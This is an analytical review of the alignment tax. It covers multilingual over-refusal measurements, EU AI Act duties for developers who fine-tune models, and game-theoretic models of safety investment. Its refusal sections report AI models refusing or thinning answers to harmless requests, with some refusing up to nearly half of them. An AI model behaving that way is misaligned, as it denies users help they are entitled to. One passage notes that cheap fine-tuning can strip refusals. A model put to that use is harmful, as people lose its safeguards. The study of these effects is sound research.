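Safety Cost covers any loss of helpfulness, so it is broader than the safety tax on reasoning. On XSTest, Gemma 3 had a Safety Cost of 38.5% in Thai and 21.0% in English, a marginal cost of 17.5 points. The marginal cost was 20.7 points on OR-Bench (28.2 minus 7.5) and 25.0 on OR-Bench-Hard (49.0 minus 24.0). The three average 21.1 points, the highest for any model in the five main languages.

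### Large gaps for two models out of four

The table shows each model's Safety Cost as a percentage, averaged over the three sets of prompts.

| Language | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.1 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 57.4 |
| Chinese | 44.1 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 55.6 |
| Vietnamese | 51.9 | 40.0 | 37.6 | 47.0 |
| Arabic | 54.7 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 44.1 |
| Korean | 53.9 | 40.6 | 37.6 | 43.8 |
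| Thai | 48.9 | 40.9 | 38.6 | 45.0 |

Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 had a higher alignment tax in all five other languages than in English. Llama 3.3 had almost the same tax on average as in English, and Qwen3 had a lower one. Yoon and colleagues write that non-English users "consistently" bear a higher tax, but that is true only of Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5.

They suggest that Llama did well in Thai because Thai is the only one of the five languages that Meta officially supports. The full results, which add French and Ukrainian, weaken this explanation. Meta supports French too, but Llama's average cost in French was 60.4%, ten points above English.

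A higher cost might be acceptable if it came with better protection. Yoon and colleagues sent harmful requests to each model and its copy, and subtracted the model's rate of unsafe answers from the copy's. In Korean, Llama's training reduced unsafe answers from 29.5% to 12.7%, a gain of 16.8 points. The gain in English was 22.5 points, so Korean speakers got less protection at a slightly higher cost. The researchers call this a double penalty and report it for most of the languages. In their published figures, it applies to nine of the 20 combinations of model and language. Four of the nine are Gemma's, where the difference in protection is only three to seven requests out of 315.

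The paper attributes Qwen3's low cost outside English to safety training that did not take effect in other languages. The Korean results fit this explanation best, since Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 10.2% of harmful requests in Korean and 6.7% in English. But the rate in Thai was the same as in English, and the rate in Chinese was lower. Even in Korean, the training prevented most unsafe answers, since the rate was 75.2% for the copy without it. It would be more accurate to say that the training was weaker in some languages.

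Separate tests in five Indian languages also found that refusal rates vary by language. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports that, in its deployment condition, Qwen3 32B refused 80.9% of harmful prompts in English and between 63.8% and 76.4% in the other languages. Gemma 3 27B refused fewer in English (71.9%) than in the other languages (74.9% to 93.0%). A model that is more likely to refuse harmful requests in another language could easily refuse more harmless ones there too.

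### Refusals and less informative answers

The effect of over-refusal is clearest on OR-Bench-Hard. Gemma 3 refused 22 of the 100 prompts in English and 33 to 53 of them in the five other languages. Qwen2.5 refused 12 in English and 16 to 26 in the others. The copies refused almost none, and the Safety Cost rose roughly in line with the extra refusals.

On XSTest and OR-Bench, refusals explain much less. Qwen2.5 refused nine XSTest prompts in English and nine in Korean, yet its Safety Cost was 34.5% in English and 52.0% in Korean. Most of that gap must come from prompts that both versions answered, so a developer who only counted refusals would miss it.

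Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort the judge's reasons for preferring one answer when both versions had complied. The most common reasons were that the preferred answer had more practical detail or covered more of the subject, followed by accuracy and clarity. The pattern was similar in every language, and the researchers concluded that safety training suppresses detail and precision.

That conclusion goes too far, because the judge was already instructed to look for missing information. In the paper's example, a question about how to test security cameras, the original Qwen2.5 listed ten steps and the copy listed 14, including checking that the camera can pan and zoom. The judge slightly preferred the longer list. None of the extra steps are sensitive, so the difference may be due to chance, especially as the researchers had told both versions to be concise. Information does seem to be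 lost even without a refusal, but this evidence can't show how much of the loss comes from withholding.

Other researchers have also found refusal counts too coarse. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biological research prompts, records partial answers separately because a model that rarely refuses can still leave out much of what a scientist needs.

### How often current models refuse harmless requests

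The older over-refusal tests have become easy for commercial models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) sent thousands of prompts from public tests to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026, and found that results on these older tests were close to saturated. *XSTest* warned from the start that a good score does not show a general strength, because its questions are short, simple and in English.

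Rates for open-weight models vary far more. For *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) took harmful requests from two public collections, replaced the dangerous terms with harmless ones, and translated the results. The table shows how often each model refused these harmless requests, averaged over 60 languages for the first collection and 44 for the second. The last two columns show how often each model answered harmful requests from the first collection.

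| Model | Harmless, first collection: refused (%) | Harmless, second collection: refused (%) | Harmful, English: answered (%) | Harmful, translated: answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.5 | 17.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 4.6 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7 | 12.8 | 13.0 | 5.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 31.8 | 45.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

A developer who tested Olmo only in English would have thought it perfectly safe on these requests. GPT-OSS was safe in nearly every language but refused between a third and nearly half of the harmless requests.

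These refusal rates are probably too high. When native or fluent speakers checked a sample, they agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. Neuwinger and colleagues also had a model review OR-Bench, and it classified about 20% of the prompts as harmful enough to refuse. If Gemma rightly refuses such a prompt in Thai but answers it in English, the refusal also adds to the Safety Cost for Thai speakers.

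Models rarely refuse ordinary questions in any language. *HealMed* (2026) put 400 medical questions to four commercial models in each of nine languages. GPT-4o had the highest refusal rate, at 0.44% overall, rising to 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% and Gemini 3 Flash none. This is reassuring for the firm that summarises hospital notes, although the study counted an answer as a refusal only if it had no useful content.

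Models don't always refuse the fewest harmless prompts in English. Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, found that the older Llama 2 7B refused 61% of harmless prompts that looked risky in English, 16% in Japanese and 1% in Italian. They generated the prompts separately in each language, so the English ones may have been harder. *TukaBench* (2026) found no clear difference in refusals of harmless prompts between English and six African languages. Models gave more off-topic answers in the African languages, but that suggests a weak grasp of the languages rather than an effect of safety training.

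### Is the altered copy a fair baseline?

Most of the Safety Costs for Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 are well below 50%, meaning the judge usually preferred the original model. In Thai, the judge still preferred the original Gemma, but by a smaller margin than in English. This may be because safety training did more harm to the Thai answers, or because disabling refusals did more harm to the English ones.

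Answer lengths give some support to the second. In English, the Gemma copy's answers were typically 0.71 times as long as the original's, while in the other languages the two were about equal in length. When Yoon and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length, Gemma's average marginal cost fell from 19.3 points to 13.3, and Qwen2.5's fell from 10.9 to 8.0.

They also compared the versions on 300 ordinary instructions that should not involve safety training. Qwen2.5's gap between English and the other languages disappeared. Gemma's shrank to 6.2 points, so perhaps a third of its original gap has nothing to do with risky-looking prompts. On general tests of ability, disabling refusals cost Gemma slightly more in the other languages than in English, which would make its marginal cost look too small. The opposite was true for Qwen2.5. These checks leave a real gap for both models, but a smaller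 one than the main results suggest.

In the best test of the baseline, the researchers trained two versions of the base model Qwen3 8B on the same 60,000 multilingual examples, without using altered copies. One version also got 20,000 examples of English safety training, and the other got 20,000 ordinary examples. The choice of baseline is usually a weakness in studies of alignment taxes, but these two models differ almost only in their safety training.

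The Safety Cost was 57.9% in English and between 39.5% and 43.8% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. The researchers left out Korean because these small models wrote broken Korean. The released Qwen3 32B also had its highest Safety Cost in English, which the researchers took as evidence that disabling refusals had not distorted their results.

In the only controlled experiment, which used Qwen3, safety training made answers in English less helpful, while the judge preferred the safety-trained model in every other language. This is unsurprising, because all the safety examples were in English. The experiment is good evidence about Qwen3 but not direct evidence about Gemma 3 or Qwen2.5, which showed the opposite pattern, with a higher alignment tax outside English. It also suggests that the difference between languages depends on each provider's training data, and that the tax is not generally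 lowest in English.

### Can the judge assess Korean and Thai?

Two papers give good reason to doubt automatic judges outside English. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five models in 25 languages and found that their verdicts often changed with the language. Average agreement was about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers on multilingual settings or less-resourced languages and found that researchers tended to trust automatic judges too much and to rely on only one.

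*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on a joint exercise in which government institutes from several countries compared an automated judge with human reviewers. The two disagreed on 6.7% of verdicts in Korean, 10.6% in Mandarin and 18.9% in Japanese. The exercise did not include Thai, and it tested a different skill, deciding whether an answer was safe. The judge's most common mistake was to accept harmful content that followed a warning.

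Yoon and colleagues had one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese rate just under 100 pairs for helpfulness. Each agreed with GPT-5-mini about 77% of the time, and most disagreements were over whether to call a tie. When both picked a winner, they picked the same one in 93% of English pairs, 88% of Korean pairs and 90% of Chinese pairs. One rater per language is limited evidence, but GPT-5-mini seems to have judged Korean nearly as well as English.

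No native speaker checked the Thai, Vietnamese or Arabic verdicts. On a subset of the prompts, the gap between Thai and English was 7.9 points with GPT-5.2 as the judge, compared with 9.6 with GPT-5-mini. Translating the Thai answers into English before judging them changed the result by less than two points, so GPT-5-mini probably interpreted the Thai correctly. But translation can hide clumsy writing, and two judges from the same company may miss the same faults, so the Thai figures deserve less confidence than the Korean ones.

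### What another language costs a developer

Suppose a product built on Gemma 3 receives 1,000 harmless requests a month that look as risky as those in OR-Bench-Hard. At the measured rates, it would refuse about 220 if the requests were in English and 410 if they were in Thai. The developer would have to handle the extra complaints, change its prompt or pick another model. The developer might never hear about answers that were less informative, since customers can't see what is missing.

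Finding these problems takes work in each language. According to *Command A* (2025), the AI company Cohere translated its English over-refusal prompts for its model Command A, then had annotators who worked in each language refine them and add more natural ones. A small developer would have to pay people to do the same work or trust the provider's tests. The developer can't measure the Safety Cost of a closed model, because that requires altering the weights.

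The causes of wrongful refusals can also differ by language, so a fix for one language may not help in another. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) studied models that rewrite hateful text in inoffensive language, as a moderation company might want. More than 30% of the Spanish texts that Qwen2.5 7B wrongly refused contained swear words. In French, the share was below 8% for every model tested, and the researchers thought the models were misreading the meaning instead.

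Weak protection may be the more expensive problem. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B refused all 100 harmful prompts in English but only 7% in Somali. Some of the other answers may have been useless, but a developer with Somali customers could not rely on the model's safety training. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that safety training in English does not reliably carry over to other European languages. Large models performed well after multilingual training, but smaller ones did worse and could need a balanced set of examples in each language.

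Neuwinger and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B this kind of training in 44 languages. Its rate of harmful answers on their first collection fell from 15.9% to 2.0%, and its refusals of the matching harmless requests barely changed. But its refusals on OR-Bench rose from 4.6% to 24.8%, and its score on school mathematics fell from 84.0 to 68.5. The researchers think the general instruction data they mixed in may partly explain the lower mathematics score, so a developer with better data might see a smaller drop. A developer with only English-speaking customers could skip this training, but one that serves several languages with the same model would give all its customers, including those who write in English, a model that is worse at mathematics.

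## The European Union's one-third rule for developers who modify models

A developer who retrains a model for several European languages probably plans to sell the product in the European Union, where changing a model usually brings no new legal duties. Under the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, most duties for a general-purpose model stay with the company that first put it on the market. The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, expects a developer to take on those duties only after a very large modification.

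### Separate rules for models and products

The Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for AI systems, the products built on them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models count as general-purpose. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplications) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters typically takes about that many operations.

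The provider of such a model must write technical documentation for regulators, give information to developers who build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. The provider must then also evaluate the model, reduce that risk, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity.

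For models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, the general-purpose rules mostly require paperwork. A provider could release a small model that never refuses a request and still comply.

*EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), by the law firm Freshfields, explains that a developer who builds a product on someone else's model is normally the provider of the system only. The duties for systems depend mainly on how people will use the product, and are much heavier for uses the Act classes as high-risk. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes that anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider under a separate rule. The firm that summarises hospital notes could therefore have many duties for its product but none for the underlying model.

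### What providers must tell developers

In its answers to common questions about the guidelines, the European Commission lists the information that model providers must offer developers without waiting for a request:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the provider's rules on acceptable use
- its architecture, number of parameters, and input and output formats
- instructions and tools for building it into a product
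- the type and origin of its training, testing and validation data, and how the provider selected them

This should help a developer decide whether a model suits a product. It would be less useful for measuring or repairing an alignment tax, because the list omits refusal rates in each language, examples of good refusals, and scores from before safety training.

A provider doesn't have to give developers this information if the model poses no systemic risk and the provider releases it free of charge under an open-source licence, with its weights and basic technical details. Paying customers have a stronger claim to the information but may struggle to enforce it. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes an IT company that built chatbots on GPT-4 and had trouble making sure that OpenAI delivered the required documents. Developers of AI systems can complain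 to the Commission's AI Office if they think a model provider is breaking the rules.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act mentions that developers may fine-tune general-purpose models into new ones, but doesn't specify when this makes the developer a provider. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a developer becomes the provider of a modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

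The rule applies only to developers other than the model's original provider. If the provider fine-tunes its own model, the result still counts as the same model, however much computing it uses, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The rule may also not apply to customers of a hosted fine-tuning service. In a footnote, the Commission suggests that control of the weights may help determine who has modified the model, and OpenAI never gave its customers the weights.

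For a typical language model, developers can estimate the computing with a formula from the guidelines:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6PD, where C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. One of the Commission's examples has 2.5 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens, which gives 1.8 × 10²³ operations. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves P unchanged, so a developer modifying this model would pass the one-third threshold only by training on more than 4 trillion tokens. A fine-tuning job with 3 million tokens uses less than a millionth of that amount.

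The one-third limit is relative, so it applies equally to large and small models. Training a larger model on the same data takes more computation, but the limit rises in proportion.

Many providers don't publish how much computing they used. If a developer can't reasonably know or estimate the figure, the Commission substitutes a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) for any other general-purpose model.

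### InstructGPT as a worked example

Suppose that a company other than OpenAI had turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT under today's rules. One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the figures in OpenAI's paper convert as follows.

| | Petaflop/s-days | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-3 | 3,640 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| One third of GPT-3's training | 1,213 | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| Substitute limit if GPT-3's figure were unknown | 386 | 3.3 × 10²² |
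| Fine-tuning InstructGPT | 65 | 5.6 × 10²¹ |

The company would have used about 5% of the computing needed to reach the limit, and about a sixth of that needed to reach the lower substitute limit.

Including the rest of the project's computing would make little difference. The European Commission lets developers leave out computing spent on training reward models, testing the finished model, and exploratory research. Contractors' pay and researchers' salaries don't count either.

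The example also shows that the amount of computing used to modify a model is only a rough guide to how much the model changes. Contractors strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, so a regulator could plausibly argue that its capabilities had changed significantly. The one-third figure is only an indicator, and the Commission says it will assess each case individually. But a developer who relied on the figure would have had good reason to think it had no obligations.

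### Duties above the limit

The Commission's public summary says that a developer who becomes a provider has to document only the modification, including any new training data. Under the guidelines, the developer must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, though both can be limited to the data used in the modification. A developer based outside the EU may also need to appoint a representative there.

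The duties are far heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The European Commission then presumes that the modified model has it too, so the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on all the duties of evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity. These legal duties could impose a substantial alignment tax on the developer. Few developers could afford to reach the one-third threshold, since a third of 10²⁵ operations is more than ten times the computation used to train GPT-3.

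The documentation burden comes from regulation more than from alignment, because a developer would have to produce the same documents for a model with no safety training. Endal and colleagues, who run or advise businesses that use AI, consider these duties manageable and point out that firms need most of the records anyway.

Uncertainty about the rules can cost developers money even when no duty applies to them. Endal and colleagues describe a Swiss company, Unique AI, that built financial products on OpenAI's models without altering them. The company still researched the Act, paid for a legal opinion and did an internal assessment before concluding that the model duties stayed with the original providers. The IT company with the GPT-4 chatbots reached a similar conclusion but decided to keep technical documentation as a precaution.

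Developers who modify a model repeatedly have another reason to keep records. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Commission hasn't explained whether several small modifications add up, and advises developers to track the running total.

### Who answers for smaller changes

Almost every modification will fall below the limit, and neither the Act nor the guidelines states who is then responsible for the changed model. Orrick interprets this to mean that the original provider remains responsible. It sees a possible exception, based on the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, if the developer markets the modified model under its own name or trademark. That exception is hard to reconcile with the guidelines, under which a modifier becomes a provider "only if" the change is significant.

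If Orrick is right about the general rule, a provider could have to keep its documentation up to date for modifications it never sees, because the Act doesn't require developers to report them. Orrick therefore advises providers to write protections into their contracts, including prompt reports of any fine-tuning, a right to audit the developer, limits on what the developer may change, and repayment of the cost of updating official documents. It also suggests that the developer cover any fine the provider receives because of the developer's breach.

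Under such a contract, a small developer could end up paying for duties that the law places on the provider, and it would lose some freedom to adapt the model. Orrick was giving advice rather than reporting on existing contracts, so it is unclear how often providers use these terms.

Providers of open-weight models can lose the AI Act's open-source exemption if their licence restricts modification, although the European Commission allows proportionate safety terms that limit uses posing a significant risk to the public. In practice, the documents for a modified open-weight model might not be updated, and the Act's rules for models do not clearly require anyone to check whether it still refuses harmful requests.

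### Small changes with large effects

The main objection to the one-third rule is that a developer can greatly change a model's risks with very little compute. Endal and colleagues raise this objection and note that critics also made it during the Commission's consultation on the draft. Strong evidence supports it, since even brief fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals.

In Huang and colleagues' experiment, ten minutes of training on eight chips taught s1.1-32B to refuse nearly every harmful request. At the speed and rate of use that the Commission assumes in its example for the Nvidia H100, a similar chip, that training took about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. The lower of the Commission's two substitute limits is about 14,000 times as high. A developer could use as little computing as Huang and colleagues did to make a model more dangerous instead of safer.

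The Commission can answer that the amount of computing used is only an indicator, and that a small modification still counts if it significantly changes the model's systemic risk. This answer works for the most advanced models, but less well for a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Removing refusals from such a model may leave its generality and capabilities largely unchanged, and there is no recognised systemic risk to change.

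The European Commission defends a high limit by arguing that it lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden. The guidelines justify duties for developers above the limit on the grounds that such a large modification probably uses a lot of new data, changes the model in ways that regulators and customers should know about, and may create systemic risks that the original provider couldn't reasonably foresee.

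Those are good reasons to regulate large modifications, but they don't show that small ones are harmless or predictable. Hawkins and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, because the same kind of harmless training made some small models less safe and others safer. The argument about burdens is more persuasive. If every fine-tuning job came with a provider's duties, thousands of small firms would have to write copyright policies and data summaries, neither of which would restore a model's refusals of harmful requests.

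A better test might measure how a modification changes the model's behaviour. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, discusses comparing a model's abilities or individual answers before and after modification, and also considers substitutes such as the amount of computing and data. Comparing behaviour could catch a change that used little computing but removed a model's safeguards. However, every developer would have to pay for the tests before knowing whether it had any duties. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, proposes a hybrid test in which computing is one part.

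Regulators could also make the original provider control what developers do. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists options such as requiring providers to block fine-tuning that would weaken safeguards, or to refuse access to developers who have broken the rules before. Providers that host their models could do this, and OpenAI and Microsoft already block some fine-tuned models. A provider has no such control once developers can download the weights. Regulating only the provider or only the developer could also change how much the other spends on safety.

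### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer who follows the one-third rule is fairly safe from the Commission. However, the guidelines are not legally binding, and a court could later disagree with the rule. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Endal and colleagues found it unclear what this later deadline means for a developer who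 makes a major change to one of those older models, and who might have to comply before the original provider does.

The EU amended the Act in 2026, delaying some requirements, simplifying duties for smaller organisations and widening the restrictions on harmful uses such as intimate deepfakes, according to the research project ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. The Commission does not appear to have changed the one-third rule. Its priorities for the year included a review of computing thresholds, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). If the EU raised the systemic-risk threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, the substitute limit for modifying systemic-risk models would also rise tenfold.

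The AI Office has since published further answers on modified models, summarised in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Responsibility may depend on who has operational control of the resulting system as well as on how much the developer changed the model. The office expects to rely mainly on technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers when those discussions fail.

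Large providers have received the most visible attention so far. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* reports that in November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026). No public decision appears to have applied the one-third rule to a developer who modified someone else's model.

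## An economic model of who pays for safety

Under the one-third rule, most developers who modify a model take on no new legal duties, so profit largely determines how much they and the provider spend on safety. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike argued that a provider is at a competitive disadvantage if its safety work makes its model less capable.

He thought even a 10% performance tax could lose a provider many customers in the long run, especially those whose software sends requests to the model through an API, because they can easily switch to a rival. His example was the image generator DALL·E 2, which had more safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney but fewer users, though he cautioned that this was "only correlation".

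Leike wrote that companies in a highly competitive market can't afford a large alignment tax if nobody enforces a common standard. Ouyang and colleagues had made a similar argument about InstructGPT, but without the condition about enforcement. When one company trains the model and another adapts it, a regulator also has to decide which of them the standard should apply to.

### Two companies improving one model

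*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models the relationship between a provider and a developer as a game. The two first agree how to split the revenue from a product. The provider then pays to bring the model up to some level of performance, and the developer pays to improve it further for its own market.

Either company may want less than the largest possible share of the revenue. For example, if improvements cost the developer half as much as they cost the provider, then by the paper's formula a provider with complete control over the split would keep only two thirds. The remaining third gives the developer a reason to improve a product that earns money for both.

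When the game has many developers, they fall into three groups: contributors improve the model before selling it, free-riders sell it as it is, and abstainers stay out of the market. A developer free-rides when the model is already profitable in the developer's field and a little more work would cost more than it brought in.

The 2023 game covers only performance. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, added safety and a regulator who can set a minimum safety level, or floor, for the provider, the developer or both. In the simplest version, safety is the only quality that matters, and buyers pay more for a safer product.

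The provider raises safety from zero to b₀, at a cost of c₀b₀². The developer raises it from b₀ to b₁, at a cost of c₁(b₁ − b₀)². Squaring makes each further improvement more expensive than the last. The product earns revenue of r·b₁, of which the provider gets a share δ and the developer gets 1 − δ. Their profits are:

provider: δ·r·b₁ − c₀b₀²

developer: (1 − δ)·r·b₁ − c₁(b₁ − b₀)²

The developer moves last, so its choice comes first in the calculation. It keeps improving the model until one more unit of safety would cost as much as it earns, which happens when (1 − δ)r = 2c₁(b₁ − b₀). Rearranging gives:

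b₁ = b₀ + (1 − δ)r / (2c₁)

The developer therefore adds the same amount whatever the provider has done, and each unit of safety from the provider raises the final level by one unit. Knowing this, the provider invests until δr = 2c₀b₀, or:

b₀ = δr / (2c₀)

### A worked example

This illustration applies the paper's equations with r = 2, c₀ = c₁ = 1, and δ fixed at 0.5, so the companies always split the revenue equally. Without rules, b₀ is 0.5 and b₁ is 1.0. The revenue is 2, and each company gets 1, spends 0.25 on safety, and keeps 0.75.

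| Rule | Safety from provider | Final safety | Provider's profit | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Developer must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Developer must reach 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Provider must reach 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Provider must reach 0.6, developer 1.2 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A floor of 0.9 for the developer makes the product less safe, even though the product was already above 0.9 before the rule. The provider knows that the developer must reach 0.9 even if the provider does nothing. In that case the developer has to spend 0.9², or 0.81, on safety, out of revenue of 0.90. It still makes a small profit, so it stays in the market and stops at the legal minimum. The provider earns 0.90 without spending anything.

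In this example, every floor from just above 0.75 to just below 1.0 lowers safety in the same way. If the floor is below that range, the provider earns more by investing as before. A floor above 1.0 makes the product safer, but the provider invests only enough to keep the developer from quitting. At a floor of 1.2, the provider invests 0.10 and the developer makes zero profit.

With floors of 0.6 for the provider and 1.2 for the developer, both companies invest more and both earn more. A promise to invest these amounts would not hold without a rule, because once the provider has invested 0.6, the developer can stop at 1.1 and earn 0.85 instead of 0.84. The provider would then earn 0.74, less than it earned with no agreement, so it has no reason to invest 0.6. Each company invests too little because it pays the whole cost of its own improvement and gets half the revenue from it.

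### How general the results are

Laufer and colleagues proved that when costs are quadratic, as they are here, and both companies get some of the revenue, at least one floor lowers safety if it applies only to the developer. These harmful floors are always below the level of safety the companies would have reached without a floor. Their range is wider when the provider gets a larger share of the revenue. In the example, if the provider got 20% of the revenue, only floors between 0.9 and 1.0 would lower safety.

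They also proved that, under the same conditions, a small enough pair of floors benefits both companies. If the provider's floor is ε above the level it would have chosen, and the developer's is 2ε above, the provider's profit changes by δrε − c₀ε² and the developer's by (1 − δ)rε − c₁ε². In the example, both expressions equal ε − ε², so floors of 0.6 and 1.2, where ε is 0.1, raise each company's profit by 0.09. Each company's gain reaches its maximum of 0.25 at floors of 1.0 and 2.0, and falls to zero at floors of 1.5 and 3.0.

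Both companies should be willing to pay for a rule that makes them keep their promises, and the researchers suggest that this may help explain why some firms call for regulation. Under the same model, a firm could also call for regulation because it would profit at the other's expense. In the example, a floor of 0.9 for the developer alone raises the provider's profit by a fifth and wipes out nearly all of the developer's.

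These numbers assume a fixed 50% split, but in the full game the companies bargain over the split after the regulator announces the rule. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard way to model this, picks the split that maximizes the product of the two profits. With a floor of 0.9 in the example, the provider's share would fall to about 20% and safety would stay at 1.0. A floor of 0.95 would still reduce safety to 0.95. Renegotiation can therefore narrow the range of floors that backfire without eliminating it.

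### Safety and performance together

The one-attribute game contains a development tax but no performance tax, because nothing gets worse as safety improves. In a second version, buyers pay for both performance and safety, and the cost of improving them can include a cross-term. If a₀ is the provider's performance level, its cost is:

c_a·a₀² + c_b·b₀² + 2c_ab·a₀b₀

When c_ab is positive, improving one quality makes it more expensive to improve the other, much like an alignment tax. With c_a = c_b = 1 and c_ab = 0.5, raising both qualities to 1 costs 3, while the costs of raising each one alone add up to 2. When c_ab is negative, improving one quality makes it cheaper to improve the other, which resembles a negative tax.

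Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 such games by computer, with no cross-term and with many combinations of floors and revenue splits. A floor again backfired when it was just below the unregulated level of safety and fell mainly on the developer. Both companies did better when the rules burdened them about equally. In another example with three developers, a floor for the developers alone made two of the three products less safe, and adding a floor for the provider prevented this.

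They then varied the cross-term. When only the developer faced a floor, the provider invested only in performance and left the safety work to the developer. When only the provider faced one and the cross-term was high, the two companies swapped roles. When neither faced a floor and the cross-term was high, both invested only in performance. But they would have earned just as much by investing only in safety, so this last result doesn't predict that companies will neglect safety.

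### Does safety sell?

In the game, buyers can tell how safe a product is and will pay for safety. Leike assumes something closer to the opposite, that customers mainly notice what safety work takes away. If buyers paid nothing for safety, neither company would invest in it without a rule, so a weak floor for developers couldn't backfire by reducing voluntary investment. The risk of backfiring is therefore more worrying for hospital software, where buyers probably care about safety, than for image generators.

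Ordinary fine-tuning sometimes makes a language model less safe, but the economic model also assumes that a developer can only make it safer. If fine-tuning destroyed a fifth of the provider's safety work in the example, the provider would invest 0.4 instead of 0.5, because part of that work would never reach the buyer. Final safety would fall from 1.0 to 0.82.

The game also leaves out harm to anyone other than the two companies. Laufer and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that a fuller analysis would have to weigh the interests of producers, consumers and outsiders. Floors that suit both companies may be too low for everyone else. In the example, the companies earn most with floors of 1.0 and 2.0, but a regulator could raise them up to 1.5 and 3.0 to protect outsiders without either company earning less than it did without rules.

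Any floor also requires a reliable measurement of safety, and automated ratings of harmful answers often differ from human ratings. The EU's rules for general-purpose models contain no numerical floor of this kind, so they provide no evidence for or against the backfiring result.

### Fees negotiated after the provider invests

In Laufer and colleagues' game, the companies fix the provider's share before it invests, so the developer cannot reward the provider for investing more. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reversed this order and found no backfiring. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests in safety first and then negotiates a fee with each of several developers, who do their own safety work and compete for customers.

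Here developers care about safety because accidents cost them money. In one of Tsoy's examples, a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency's reputation suffers. These costs fall as the total amount of safety data rises:

total = k + n^ρ

The developer collects k examples and the provider collects n. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the provider's general examples carry over to the developer's task.

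Suppose there are 100 developers, ρ is 0.5, and an example costs everyone the same. Each developer wants a total of 100 examples, the provider charges flat fees, and the two sides have equal bargaining power. By Tsoy's formulas, the provider collects about 625 examples, which are worth as much to each developer as 25 of its own, and each developer collects the other 75. The industry would spend less if the provider collected 2,500, worth 50 to each developer, because the total collected would fall from 8,125 examples to 7,500. The provider stops at 625 because it pays for every example but receives, through its fees, only half of what the developers save.

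Every product in this illustration is equally safe either way, but who does the safety work changes. A provider with more bargaining power would do more of it because it could charge for more of the savings.

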